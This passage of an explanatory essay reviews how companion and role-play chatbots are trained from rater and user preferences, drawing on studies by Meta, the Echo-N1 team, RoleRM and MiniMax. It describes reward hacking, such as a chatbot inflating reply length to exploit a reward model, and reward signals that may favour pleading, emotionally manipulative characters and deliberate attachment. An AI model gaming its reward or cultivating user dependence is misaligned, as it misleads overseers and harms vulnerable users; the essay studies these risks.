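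Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's emoji habit came from the conversations used in training. A conversation history full of emojis leads the chatbot to write more of them, and training can strengthen this tendency. The team now cleans those conversations as well as checking the reward model.

Their explanation is plausible, but they report no matching run with emojis removed from the histories. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to affectionate or excited wording, which often comes with emojis. Deleting the emojis would leave that wording, and the chatbot would still learn both together. Similarly, if a company hid the words "don't leave me" from its reward model, a captain's other lines could still score highly for desperation, and a history of kept replies in which he had already pleaded would encourage more pleading.

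Nie and colleagues describe version 12's emoji use as aggressive, but their results table shows emojis in 16.7% of its replies, compared with 27.8% for version 1. The description and the table may refer to different sets of conversations.

### How reliable the raters were

Raters follow written instructions, and a company can check them against one another, but Meta's raters still disagreed a lot about which replies were engaging. In one experiment, Meta had three people judge each pair of replies. A trained reward model agreed with a randomly chosen judge about 60% of the time, hardly better than before training. On pairs where all three judges agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71% with training. So the raters shared some preferences, but one person's choices were too noisy to measure what the model had learned.

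Their judgements also went out of date quickly. Meta took a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 and tested it on later comparisons by raters who had chatted with the characters themselves. It was right 50.3% of the time in October and 50.0% in November, no better than chance. Training on each new batch raised accuracy on that batch to between 63% and 67%. Conversations went out of date too. When Meta trained two copies of one model, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth than the copy trained on conversations with earlier versions. A company therefore has a reason to keep collecting users' chats even if it never trains on their ratings.

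Selecting chats for training can unintentionally change a chatbot's character. Meta's engineers wanted to focus on difficult conversations, so they first selected those whose replies had the lowest average scores. This overrepresented role-play and romantic conversations by a factor of four, because long conversations received lower scores regardless of quality. Instead of training on this selection, the engineers switched to conversations in which different replies to the same message received widely different scores.

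Raters were told to choose the more engaging reply, and a reply can be engaging because of its immersion or its emotional pull. There is good evidence that immersion improved. Characters broke their instructions in 26.6% of replies from version 2 and 5.8% from version 8, as judged by a language model. On a broader set of tests, the rate fell less, from about 27% to 16%. The share of replies with a positive tone also rose from 47% to 63% over the first eight versions. Since characters both followed their instructions more often and became more positive, it is unclear from the rise in engagement which change users responded to.

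Nie and colleagues report no measure of dependence or wellbeing, although they describe the product as serving "entertainment, social connections and well-being". They track preachiness, needless refusals and badly formatted text. Like Chai's safety measures, these checks would miss a character who pleads with the user, and some pleading might even count as positive in tone.

To catch superficial habits, Meta's engineers compare how often a feature, such as the phrase "I feel like", appears in chosen and rejected replies. They could count pleas, declarations of need and expressions of guilt in the same way. A week-long test would still reveal little about attachment, since participants' sadness at parting from warm chatbots grew over the four weeks of the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

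### Harder reward models to fool

Two groups have tried to build better reward models for companions and role-play. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot for the company NatureSelect. To judge empathy, they used a language model that writes out its reasoning about what the user seems to need before giving a verdict. For comparison, they used the same preferences to train WorldPM, an existing reward model that reads a reply and returns a single number.

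On held-out comparisons, WorldPM was right 98% of the time and the reasoning judge 93%. WorldPM also did better on replies from an unfamiliar chatbot. But when Zhang and colleagues used WorldPM to train their own chatbot, its replies grew longer within a few steps until they hit the maximum length. The preferred replies in the training data had usually been longer, so WorldPM had learned to reward length. A reward model can therefore do well on an ordinary accuracy test and still be easy to exploit. Training with the reasoning judge was steadier and did not collapse in this way.

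Zhang and colleagues also found two ways to make WorldPM more robust, though both only delayed the runaway growth in reply length. One was to score each reply by comparing it with a good reference answer, which moved the start of the growth from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The other was to reward the chatbot for beating the reference but not for the size of the win, so adding another paragraph to a reply that is already clearly better brings no extra reward.

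A separate judge rated how human a reply sounded. When it saw only the reply, it was 91% accurate, but the chatbot learned to produce natural-sounding lines that ignored the conversation. A judge that also saw the conversation was slightly less accurate but much more useful for training. This supports Meta's decision to give its reward model more context.

None of these remedies targets emotional pull. Zhang and colleagues used preferences from annotators and Google's Gemini model to train a chatbot to respond better to feelings. A judge that can't be fooled by length could still reward a captain for being convincingly heartbroken. They tested the finished chatbot partly on 30 simulated people in distress. By the test's standard, it helped 14 of them, while the model it started from helped none. Such a test can't show whether real users would come to depend on the chatbot.

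*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the quality of the comparisons. In its benchmark, a reward model chooses between two replies from the same character in the same scene. The best general-purpose reward models chose correctly about 70% of the time, and some others did no better than chance. RoleRM, which Ding and colleagues trained for role-play, scored 88.3%.

Trained annotators produced RoleRM's training data by ranking five replies to the same message. Each ranking was turned into preference pairs in three ways. Pairing only neighbours, such as first with second and second with third, gives four pairs, and training on these was unstable because the differences were slight. Comparing the best and worst replies with all the others gives seven pairs, and using every possible pair gives ten. Both of these methods worked better, especially after several annotators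 had checked the uncertain cases and discarded those they could not settle.

Swipes yield a less informative version of this data. A user who keeps the last of five replies also produces four pairs, but these don't rank the rejected replies against each other. The developer also can't ask three other people whether they would have made the same choice at that moment in their own story. The developer could still show raters a sample of swipe pairs and measure how often they agree with the user. Frequent disagreement might mean that the user swiped carelessly, or wanted something a stranger wouldn't recognise.

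RoleRM had an advantage on the benchmark over models trained for other purposes, because the annotators who produced its training data followed criteria that included the benchmark's own categories. Its 88.3% score measures agreement with human choices, and Ding and colleagues report no chatbot trained with RoleRM. Given WorldPM's failure, that accuracy is a poor guide to how RoleRM would behave as a reward.

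Ding and colleagues also told paid annotators to favour vivid replies and mark down "emotional flatness". That is reasonable advice for judging fiction, but it builds a preference for emotional replies into the reward before any user has swiped.

### Rerolls at the confession scene

MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the character app Talkie, does report using rerolls. In *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, its 2026 account of the role-play model M2-her, the company writes that people press "regenerate" mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love. MiniMax thinks they are looking for their own "perfect moment".

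The company gives no figures, but this pattern would affect any preference pairs made from rerolls. If one message in ten belonged to an emotional turning point, and users rerolled there four times as often as elsewhere, those messages would supply 31% of the rerolls. Most of the training pairs would still come from ordinary scenes, but emotional turning points would be overrepresented. The training wouldn't necessarily favor more intense replies, because both replies at a confession of love are likely to be emotional, and the user may be swiping past a clumsy declaration to find a quieter one.

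MiniMax describes collecting signals such as regeneration patterns and how long people stay engaged, filtering out unreliable ones, and using the rest in reinforcement learning. It found that session length predicted satisfaction better than message count did, but it does not explain how it measured satisfaction. The model also tended to overfit, often by the second pass through the data, so engineers stopped training early when its replies became less varied.

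It is unclear how much of this feedback came from ordinary users. In the longer version of its account, MiniMax attributes the feedback to "data specialists", and its method includes correcting for differences between annotators. MiniMax may have combined users' behaviour with paid judgements, as Meta did, but it does not give the proportions or test one source against the other.

MiniMax is more open about wanting attachment. It believes that people stay long term when they form a stable emotional connection with a character, and writes that "we continuously deepen emotional bonds". Its automatic test for role-play quality mostly checks for mistakes, such as forgotten relationships and impossible events, and avoiding these would help immersion. But the test also penalises replies that give the user no opening to answer, so a reply in which a captain ends the scene by closing his cabin door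 could lose marks.

MiniMax also found a problem with A/B tests that may apply to Meta's. Long-term users knew their characters so well that a new model, even one MiniMax considered better, could feel like a different person. Some complained on social media or switched back to the old version. MiniMax eventually built a way to test new models only on characters the user had not met before. Without this, a new version of the captain that pleads less could lose an A/B test just because devoted users miss the old one.
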